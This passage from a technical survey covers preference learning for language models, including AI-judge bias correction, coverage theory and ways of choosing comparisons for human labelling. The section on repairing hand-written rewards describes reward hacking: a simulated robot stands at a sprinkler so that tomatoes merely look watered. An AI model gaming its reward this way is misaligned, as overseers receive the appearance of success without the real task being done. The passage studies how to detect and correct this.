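| Tülu | Tülu's | 49.8–60.0 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu | Tülu's and Skywork's | 64.8–68.7 | 59.8–60.4 |
| Tülu | Skywork's only | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tülu's | 69.4 | 56.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tülu's and Skywork's | 71.9–72.9 | 54.5–55.8 |

The reward models with the highest test scores produced the worst policies in this table. When the same reward models were used only to pick the best of 16 responses from the Tülu policy, the ones built from Llama did best. Their mismatch with the policy therefore hurt results when the policy could move towards whatever they overrated. Reward models were also found to slightly favour text from the model they were built from, which may be part of the reason.

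This is only indirect evidence about the effect of a dataset's responses. The Llama-based reward model in the fourth row was trained on the same comparisons as the Tülu-based ones in the first, so the comparisons cannot explain the gap between them. Training only on Skywork's comparisons changed the prompts, responses and labels together. Sun and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of the responses much better, and its results depend on the model.

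### How coverage improves from round to round

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of why on-policy data can help. It describes responses by numerical features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The responses in a dataset can be used to estimate a feature's weight only if they differ in that feature. The paper defines the coverage C as the smallest number for which every combination of features varies at most C times as much under the optimal policy as under the policy that wrote the responses. C equals 1 when the two policies are identical. Huang and colleagues' coverage, described earlier, is an average of density ratios, but both quantities measure how rarely the judge sees the responses that matter.

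Kim and colleagues prove that if all n comparisons come from the starting policy, then in the worst case no method can reduce the error much below √(C/n). Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about C/ε² labels. If a different language model wrote the responses, C is that model's coverage instead of the starting policy's.

On-policy DPO avoids this limit by collecting labels in rounds. After the first batch, the policy is closer to the optimal one and covers it better, so the next batch is more informative. If each batch is large enough, the total number of labels grows only as C · log(1/ε). With C = 100, an error of ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, a fixed dataset would need 10,000 labels, while on-policy training would need about 230.

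The logarithmic rate cannot hold indefinitely as the error shrinks, because the judge's choices are partly random. Even with perfect coverage, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. For an error of 0.01, that is about 10,000 labels, whereas the logarithmic formula gives 460. The formula applies when poor coverage is the main obstacle. On-policy training would still need far fewer labels than the million that a fixed dataset would take.

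The theory also assumes that the true judge labels every batch. With a proxy judge, on-policy training would approach the policy that scores highest under the proxy just as quickly. New responses improve coverage but don't correct the judge's errors, and few developers can get experts to label every round. A practical compromise is to use AI labels for the current model's responses and human labels for older responses that already have them.

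### Weighting the old comparisons

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapt the debiased loss to this arrangement. They assume that the prompts come from the same distribution but allow the responses to come from different models. Each human-labelled pair receives a weight, the product of the density ratios of its two responses:

w = [π_A(y₁|x) / π_H(y₁|x)] · [π_A(y₂|x) / π_H(y₂|x)]

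The weight is large if the current model would write this pair more often than the old model did. The AI judge also labels the human-labelled pairs, and the loss, called DB-DPO (DDPO in the paper's first version), is

average of ℓ(s, ẑ) over the N AI-labelled pairs + average of w · [ℓ(s, z) − ℓ(s, ẑ)] over the n human-labelled pairs

As in the image version, z is the human label, ẑ is the AI label and s is the policy's score for the pair; only w is new. The bracket simplifies to (ẑ − z) · s, which is zero when the two labels agree, so the weights matter only on pairs where the labels differ.

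Without weights, the correction is the wrong size for some pairs of the three responses. Suppose the current model writes A, B and C equally often, while the old model wrote them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. Pairs of A and B then make up 22% of the current model's pairs but only 6% of the old model's. The proxy judge that favours length makes its worst mistake on these pairs, and an unweighted correction removes only 27% of the error. The corrected probability that A beats B rises from 0.27 to 0.39, when it should be 0.73, so B stays ahead of A however many labels the developer buys. On pairs of B and C, which are more common in the old model's data than in the current model's, the correction overshoots and gives B a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.73.

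Weighting the pair A and B by 3.7 and the pair B and C by 0.62 corrects both errors. Ordinary DPO trained on enough of the old human labels would have ranked all three responses correctly without weights. Debiasing is more sensitive to a mismatch in responses, because it uses errors measured in one dataset to correct labels in another.

Weighting also makes the correction noisier, since a few pairs count for much more than the rest. A standard approximation for the effective number of labels is n divided by the average of w². In this example, 1,000 weighted human labels would give about the same precision as 360 unweighted ones.

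If the old model never wrote A, the labelled pairs contain no examples of the proxy judge's errors on A, so no weight can remove those errors from the loss. Responses in the old dataset that the current model never writes get zero weight, so the human labels on them go unused. If the prompts also differ, the weight must also be multiplied by p_A(x)/p_H(x), but this factor can't correct for kinds of prompt that are missing from the human-labelled data.

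The exact ratios are rarely practical for text. If the current model gives each of the 200 tokens in a pair a probability 2% higher than the old model did, the weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. The developer may also not know which model wrote the old responses. Xia and colleagues therefore train a classifier to tell the two sources apart. With equal numbers of responses from each source, the classifier's odds that a response came from the current model estimate its density ratio. They split the prompts in half so that the classifier never weights a pair it was trained on.

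They then limit the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25 and rescale them to average 1. This keeps training stable but removes much of the correction. With the same limits, the corrected probability that A beats B in the example would be only 0.44, so B would still rank above A.

### Three sources of error

For DB-DPO, Xia and colleagues prove that the true reward falls short of the best policy's by at most a constant times

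(1/(βε)) · [ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · (error in the weights) ]

where v measures how complex the set of possible policies is, ν is the rate at which the two judges disagree, and ε is a lower limit on the reference policy's probabilities and on the weights.

The term √(v/N) comes from having a limited number of AI labels, and the developer can make it as small as they like by collecting more. The middle term comes from using the human labels to measure how the judges differ. If the judges seldom disree, there is little to measure, and a few human labels are enough. The last term is zero if the developer knows the weights exactly or if the same model wrote both sets of responses. Otherwise, more labels of either kind reduce it only if they improve the estimated weights. Like the middle term, it shrinks when the judges agree more often, because a wrong weight causes no error on a pair where they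 agree.

Xia and colleagues compare the middle term with √(v/n), the rate for human labels alone, which may make AI labels look more useful than they are. With four AI labels for every human one and judges who disagree on 37% of pairs, the first two terms are 0.50 and 0.61 in units of √(v/n). Their total is 1.11, compared with 1 for human labels alone. If the constants are equal, AI labels start to improve the bound at about 6.5 for every human label. The earlier calculation for averages was stricter, since full correction helped only when the judges agreed more than 75% of the time, however many AI labels there were.

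A developer can't use the bound to decide how many labels to buy. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half under the reference policy, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the factor 1/ε is at least 10³⁰.

### Preference probabilities without a reward model

DB-DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry model. The same paper offers an alternative, DIPO, a debiased form of identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims to

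maximise: P(a response from π beats a response from π₀) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The probability is over random prompts and responses, and a person chooses the winner. This objective makes sense even for a judge with circular preferences, which no reward function can reproduce.

To estimate the probability, DIPO has the AI judge compare new responses from the current policy with responses from the reference policy. It then subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled pairs, which are weighted to resemble the new comparisons. Because the policy keeps changing, DIPO has to recalculate the weights throughout training, and they become more extreme as the policy moves away from the old responses. It also needs new responses and AI judgements at every step, so it requires considerably more computation than DB-DPO.

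In return, DIPO can make better use of an AI judge that reports probabilities. Its bound multiplies the error in the weights by the gap between the AI judge's preference probabilities and people's, so the product is small if either the weights or the AI judge's probabilities are accurate. The disagreement rate ν in DB-DPO's bound can stay high even when the AI judge's probabilities match people's exactly, because two labels from the same true judge differ 33% of the time in the three-response example.

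In the February 2026 version of the paper, Xia and colleagues prove that DIPO estimates the probability more accurately than using human labels alone, assuming that the AI judge's probabilities converge to people's as the datasets grow. A judge with a lasting preference for longer responses does not meet this assumption.

### Random flips and a weak judge

The February version tests DB-DPO on three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarising forum posts and answering single questions. Xia and colleagues took comparisons with known labels, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI judge, and restored the true labels on a random 20% of the pairs. They also ran a dialogue test without flips, in which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was the AI judge and a much larger model supplied the true labels. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs.

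| Task | Before preference training | Mixed labels | DB-DPO | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue with the weak judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The win rates for film reviews compare the trained model with the same model before preference training. The other win rates compare it with reference answers, using responses sampled at a low temperature. With 5,000 test prompts, the 95% margin of error on the film-review figures is about one percentage point or less, not including variation between training runs.

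DB-DPO closed 77–92% of the gap between training on mixed labels and training on true labels when the errors were random, but only 60% with the weak judge, whose errors probably depended on the content of the responses. Random errors are also the easiest to handle with other methods. With about a third of the mixed labels wrong, a smaller β or the loss for a known flip rate might have closed much of the same gap. Both sets of labels came from the same pool of pairs, so the correct weights were all 1 and these experiments did not test the weighting.

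The results for DIPO suggest that full correction relied too heavily on the AI labels. Xia and colleagues also tried DIPO+, which adds an estimate from the human labels alone. If both estimates use the same weights, this is equivalent to halving the weight on the AI labels. On summaries at a low temperature, the win rate was 66.2% with mixed labels, 71.7% with DIPO and 77.6% with DIPO+. When 40% of labels are flipped, the earlier formula for averages gives a best weight of only 0.2, so reducing the weight should help. Adding the second estimate also doubles the preference term relative to the KL penalty, which may account for some of the gain.

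### Judges with built-in biases

A December 2026 revision of the paper uses judges with systematic biases and takes the human-labelled responses from a different source. Each judge is a weak model with an added rule that overrides its own preference on some pairs. The last column applies the earlier formula for estimating an average with full correction.

| Task | Added rule | Agreement with the target labels | One target label counts as |
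|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Choose the first review if the two seem similarly positive | 63.0% | 0.68 |
| Summaries | Choose the longer summary if the lengths differ by more than 4.5 words | 63.1% | 0.68 |
| Dialogue | Choose the response the judge itself finds clearly more probable | 67.1% | 0.76 |

The biases are strong. The threshold for summaries is half the standard deviation of the length differences, so if those differences are roughly normal, length alone decides about 62% of pairs. If the order of the film reviews is random, the bias on them is milder than it looks, because it only adds noise to close pairs.

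At these agreement rates, the formula implies that a developer estimating an average would do better to discard the AI labels than to apply the full correction. The formula may not hold for training a policy. Training one on the target labels alone, as Pham and colleagues did with images, would test this directly. Xia and colleagues compare their methods with training on mixed labels and on a full set of true labels. Their results support correcting a biased judge's labels if a developer uses them, but don't show that the labels are worth using.

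The target labels in this version also come from models, with a sentiment model used for the reviews and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other two tasks. This makes it possible to build in a known bias and measure how much of it the correction removes. Real annotators would be less consistent, so the correction would need more labels to measure the same bias. A model used in place of annotators may also share some of the AI judge's preferences, and the correction can't detect errors that both make.

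Using the estimated weights instead of equal ones brought only a small gain. A large gain was unlikely because no weight could be more than about 1.6 times another. Better weights would also not have solved a further problem with the film reviews, which is that the formula for w assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent, but Xia and colleagues deliberately paired positive reviews with negative ones. The sentiment model's log-odds for the two reviews differed by at least 2, roughly the difference between a 27% and a 73% chance of being positive. The AI judge's bias appears when two reviews seem alike, and this pairing leaves few such pairs in the labelled data. Target labels on a few hundred close pairs from the current model would measure the bias directly.

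## Choosing which comparisons humans should label

A developer who can afford a few thousand human labels can assign them to comparisons at random, as Pham and colleagues did with images, or choose which comparisons to label. Random assignment is an inefficient way to find an AI judge's mistakes, because if the judge agrees with people on 83% of pairs, about five in six human labels only repeat the judge's.

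### Looking for mislabelled pairs

In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use a reward model to decide which labels people should check. GPT-4o first labels every comparison, using a short description of the task and of a good answer. The researchers then train a reward model on these labels, score the same comparisons with it, and subtract the score of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it preferred.

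A large positive difference means the label fits the patterns the reward model learned from the rest of the data. A difference near or below zero means the label doesn't fit them, even though the model was trained on it. Such a pair may be hard or mislabelled.

When the pairs are sorted from the largest difference to the smallest, their differences form a curve with two bends. The method treats labels before the first bend as correct and those after the second as suspect. It automatically reverses the labels of the pairs with the most negative differences. For example, if the first bend is at a difference of 3, the method reverses the label of every pair below −3, and people start with the pairs just above −3.

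The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look safe. The method first leaves out a large share of the pairs before the curve's second bend, because many of their labels are doubtful, and readmits them as the data get cleaner. The new model produces a new curve, people label another batch, and the cycle repeats. Xu and colleagues run this cycle on a random quarter of the dataset, with people labelling 4% of that quarter in each round. The last reward model then relabels everything.

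They tested the method on 161,000 training comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, HH-RLHF, and on OpenAI's dataset of 93,000 summary comparisons. On dialogue, GPT-4o's labels alone gave an accuracy of 74.7% on new comparisons. Adding human labels for 6% of the dataset, about 9,700 comparisons, raised this to 89.6%. On summaries, human labels for 7% of the dataset raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. At the earlier price for crowd workers, the human labels for dialogue would cost about $40,000, compared with $670,000 for labeling the full set.

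Xu and colleagues also used the relabelled data to train a small language model with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before preference training.

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
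| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so RLTHF's lead over the full set of human labels is only slightly larger than chance could explain.

The choice of pairs explains only part of RLTHF's advantage over random labelling. In a separate test on dialogue with GPT-4o mini, five rounds of targeted labels raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. The same number of targeted labels raised it only to 75.8% when the human labels were not repeated and doubtful pairs were kept. The random baseline also lacked the repeated labels and the filtering of doubtful pairs, so a fairer comparison would add both.

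### Where the human labels came from

Xu and colleagues used existing human labels for these experiments rather than collecting new ones. They first trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which changed 25% of the labels in the dialogue data and 20% in the summaries. They treated the altered labels as ground truth throughout and looked them up whenever the method required a human label.

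Xu and colleagues reason that the public datasets contain many mistakes, and that annotators with less to do would make fewer. Reversing the labels did raise the DPO-trained model's win rate on dialogue, from 51.0% with the original labels to 55.7%. But the reversal also makes the 6% figure hard to interpret, because the "human" judge in the experiment is largely a reward model, which gives the same answer every time and follows patterns that another reward model can learn easily. A model that reproduced the altered dialogue labels perfectly would match only 75% of the originals. Each altered label also depends on all 161,000 human choices, which a developer who buys 9,700 labels won't have.

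Real annotators would probably do worse, because RLTHF sends them the close pairs on which people often disagree. The method would then repeat each of their mistakes four times.

Even a baseline trained only on human labels can be a poor basis for comparison. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) spreads a small number of labels across the dialogue data. With IPO, the resulting model won 76.2% of blind human comparisons against a model trained on 50,000 original labels, a hundred times as many. But it won only 52.6% against a baseline with random labelling, so the training on the original labels may have gone badly.

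A more basic limit is that RLTHF flags labels that don't fit the others, so it can miss wrong labels that follow a consistent pattern. Suppose the AI judge chooses painkillers for every headache, including morning headaches, for which that choice is wrong. The reward model learns this rule easily and gives all the headache labels large positive differences, so RLTHF doesn't send them to people for correction. Xu and colleagues do have people check some of the most trusted labels at the start, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 dialogue pairs. If 5% of those pairs concerned morning headaches, people would check only eight.

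### Other ways to pick the pairs

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found that an AI judge's stated confidence is an unreliable guide to which comparisons humans should label. On one set of chat answers, GPT-4 Turbo matched the majority of human annotators 72% of the time, and its stated probabilities were off by 22 percentage points on average, usually because they were too high. Jung and colleagues cut the error to about 10 points by showing the model examples of five annotators' choices, one annotator at a time, and measuring how often its answers agreed with each other.

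They then used 500 human-labelled comparisons to set a confidence threshold. Pairs below the threshold went to a stronger model, and the system gave no answer if the strongest model was also unsure. With a target of 90% agreement with people on summaries, the system answered 56% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. A developer could send the other 44% to people, far more than RLTHF's 7%.

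*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2025) introduces HyPER, which predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mixture of human and AI labels. HyPER then sends comparisons to people or to the AI judge to get the mixture with the best predicted performance. This criterion is more direct than likely error, because correcting a wrong label helps little if the reward model would have learned the same thing without the correction. But to learn to make these predictions, a developer needs comparisons labeled by both people and the AI judge, and results from reward models trained on different mixtures. The best mixture also depends on the test used to measure performance, so a developer whose test has no medical questions would have no reason to send medical comparisons to doctors.

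Choosing pairs doesn't always help. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random choice with a method that selects prompts on which the policy's answers vary most, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward. Models with up to seven billion parameters were trained on their own responses. Selection did not consistently improve win rates, and each round took about 20 times as long. Its one clear benefit was stability. With one small model, some runs on random pairs lost much of their general ability, and selection prevented this.

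These results from Oh and colleagues don't rule out targeted correction. Every label in their experiments came from the judge whose preferences the model was meant to follow, and unselected pairs weren't used in training. In RLTHF, unselected pairs keep their AI labels, so a human label can also correct a wrong AI label.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

A consistent bias that RLTHF would miss can become obvious once a policy optimises for it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, choose comparisons on this principle. Their proxy is a reward function that a person wrote by hand, and they use preferences to learn a correction g:

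repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

Each round begins by training a policy on the current reward. The judge then compares recordings of this policy with recordings of a reference policy, which might imitate a few expert demonstrations. These comparisons expose a trained policy that scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

The correction has to fit the judge's choices, subject to two penalties. The first discourages any change where the hand-written reward already ranked a pair correctly. The second applies to pairs it ranked wrongly and discourages changing the better recording's score, so the correction mostly lowers the score of the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect hand-written rewards to fail mainly by overrating something. Without the penalties, the correction tended to reward whatever the reference policy did, including its mistakes.

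A proof in the paper shows how many labels this can save in a favourable case. There are n possible actions, and the only harmful error is that the hand-written reward ranks a bad action first. One label comparing that action with the reference policy's choice fixes the error, whereas comparing actions at random takes n/2 labels on average to reach the bad one, or 50 for 100 actions.

The experiments used the traffic, diabetes and pandemic simulations from Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's hand-written reward counts tomatoes that look watered, and standing at a sprinkler makes them all look watered.

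After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced better policies than every alternative in three of the four simulations. In traffic, they did about as well as learning a reward from scratch. Two rounds took 722 labels each in the tomato and traffic simulations, 3,042 in diabetes and 12,482 in the pandemic. The number of labels saved varied too much between simulations to give a single figure. In the tomato simulation, even after 1,800 labels, a reward function learned from scratch still rewarded the robot for being on any tomato square, so the robot stayed on one. With nine repetitions, repair was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round of every simulation except traffic.

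The true reward generated all these labels through the Bradley–Terry model, so no person judged the recordings. The comparisons also overlap. In the tomato grid, each round compared every one of 19 recordings of one policy with every one of 19 recordings of the other, which produced 361 labels from only 38 recordings. Repair also depends on a reasonable initial reward, and it failed to reach near-optimal performance on the tomato grid when that reward was random. It can also stop improving too soon, because further labels change little once the policy beats the reference policy and the reward ranks the two correctly, even if a better policy exists.

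The same way of choosing pairs would suit an AI judge that favors long answers. In the three-response example, a policy trained on that judge's labels writes the long answer, B, two-thirds of the time. If people compared this policy's responses with the reference policy's, about 45% of the pairs with different responses would pair A with B, the comparison the judge gets most wrong. If both responses came from the reference policy, the share would be a third.

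### What targeted labels reveal about average error

Targeted labels are good for finding mistakes but distort estimates of how common they are. Suppose an AI judge labels 2,000 hard comparisons and 8,000 easy ones, and is wrong on 40% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones. It makes 800 + 400 = 1,200 errors, an overall error rate of 12%, but humans who checked only the hard comparisons would find a rate of 40%.

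Now suppose people label 800 hard pairs and 200 easy ones. They find 320 errors among the hard pairs and 10 among the easy ones, an overall error rate of 33%. If the developer treated these labels as a random sample in the debiased loss, the correction would be almost three times as large as it should be.

The remedy is to choose pairs at random with known probabilities and divide each error by the probability of selecting its pair. Here each hard pair had a 0.4 chance of selection and each easy pair a 0.025 chance, so the estimated number of errors is

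320 / 0.4 + 10 / 0.025 = 800 + 400 = 1,200

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, build this division into the difference estimator:

estimate = average over all N pairs of [ F + (Y − F) · ξ/π ]

F is the AI label, Y is the human label, and π is the probability of asking a person to label the pair. The indicator ξ is 1 if a person labelled the pair and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average for any choice of probabilities above zero, but a bad choice makes it noisy. Its variance is lowest when π is proportional to the square root of the AI label's expected squared error on that pair. The AI judge in the example is wrong eight times as often on hard pairs, so a hard pair should be √8, or about 2.8, times as likely as an easy one to be sent to a person.

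| Human labels (hard, easy) | Error rate without weights | Error rate with weights | Standard error with weights | Equivalent number of random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 800 (random) | 12% | 12% | 1.04 points | 1,000 |
| 414, 586 (best) | 19% | 12% | 0.90 points | 1,290 |
| 800, 200 | 33% | 12% | 1.30 points | 670 |
| 1,000, 0 | 40% | no estimate | – | – |

Choosing the best mix of hard and easy pairs improves the estimate as much as collecting 29% more labels would, but labeling too many hard pairs makes it worse than picking pairs at random. People then label so few easy pairs that each error found among them counts as 40, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate a great deal. If people label only hard pairs, the estimate misses the 400 errors on the easy pairs, and weighting can't correct for that.

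In practice, a developer has to guess where the errors are, and bad guesses can make estimates from targeted sampling noisier than those from random sampling. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) found this in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, using survey data on a presidential candidate's approval and a prediction model that was trained on few examples and estimated its own uncertainty poorly. They recommend mixing the two sampling methods, with more random sampling when the uncertainty scores are less reliable.

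How many human labels to buy is a separate decision. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share for estimating an average when people label at random:

share = √( (AI price / human price) · E / (V − E) )

V is the variance of the human labels, and E is the AI judge's average squared error. In the earlier balanced example with 83% agreement, V is 0.25 and E is 0.17. At the earlier prices, the best share of comparisons for humans to label is about 7% with crowd workers and 1.3% with doctors. As with full correction, the AI labels stop being useful at about 75% agreement. Targeting which comparisons humans label improves on random choice only if the AI judge's error rate varies across kinds of comparison.

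RLTHF picks pairs by a cut-off, so within a round some pairs are certain to go to a person and the rest have no chance. The resulting human labels can replace wrong ones, but they can't be used to estimate the AI judge's overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues' selection for Skywork-Reward-V2 has the same drawback. A developer can avoid it by setting aside part of the budget for a random sample, or by drawing every pair from a chosen probability distribution, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) does in its theory of which comparisons to buy.

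### Rationing labels among people

When users want different things, choosing which comparisons to label also means choosing whose preferences to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) examines who benefits from this choice. In the study, an AI model reads a person's profile and predicts which of two responses that person would prefer. People's own labels replace the predictions for 20% of comparisons.

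Ding and colleagues score how well the data represent each person as 100% minus the average squared error of the labels, with a person's own labels counted as free of error. To find likely errors, they ask three other AI models for predictions. If the first model gives response 1 a probability of p and the others average μ, the expected squared error is

μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

When p = 0.9, this is 0.09 if the other models also average 0.9, and 0.57 if they average 0.3. The method can therefore find confident but wrong predictions, which a search for uncertain predictions would miss.

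The method can also give extra weight to a group the developer wants to favour and to people whose preferences the data represent poorly. The table shows results for profiles of people in Africa, where the favoured group is a random tenth of the profiles.

| How the developer chose the 20% | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
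| At random | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| Where the first model was least certain | 86.8% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| By expected error, equal weights | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| By expected error, with both priorities | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Choosing comparisons with uncertain predictions improved the average but did no better than random choice for the worst-represented tenth. A developer who looked only at the average would not notice this. Choosing comparisons by expected error helped everyone, and favouring one group under this method harmed the others only slightly.

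Favouring one group more strongly had greater downsides. Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a favoured group, a tenth of the population, without protecting badly represented people. The favoured group then received over a third of the human labels, and its score rose by nine to ten points across the four regions in the main tests. The average score and the scores of the worst-represented people fell.

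Most of the effect of these priorities disappeared in training. Ding and colleagues trained policies with DPO on the mixed labels and measured how well each policy predicted people's preferences. Choosing comparisons by expected error, with both priorities, closed 75–86% of the average gap between all-AI and all-true labels, while choosing those with uncertain predictions closed 40–49%. But varying the priorities, which they did in two regions, changed the scores for people in the training data by at most 0.13 points. Favouring a group when buying labels may therefore do little for that group in the trained model.

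The preferences behind these results are synthetic. Ding and colleagues also used real survey answers, but only to test the choice of labels, not to train a policy. In a small test, 13 people ranked answers by how well they suited a described person. The policy trained with 20% true labels had almost the same average rank as the one trained entirely on true labels, but it came first less often (27% vs. 38%). The raters were judging on behalf of imagined people, so their rankings are also proxy labels.
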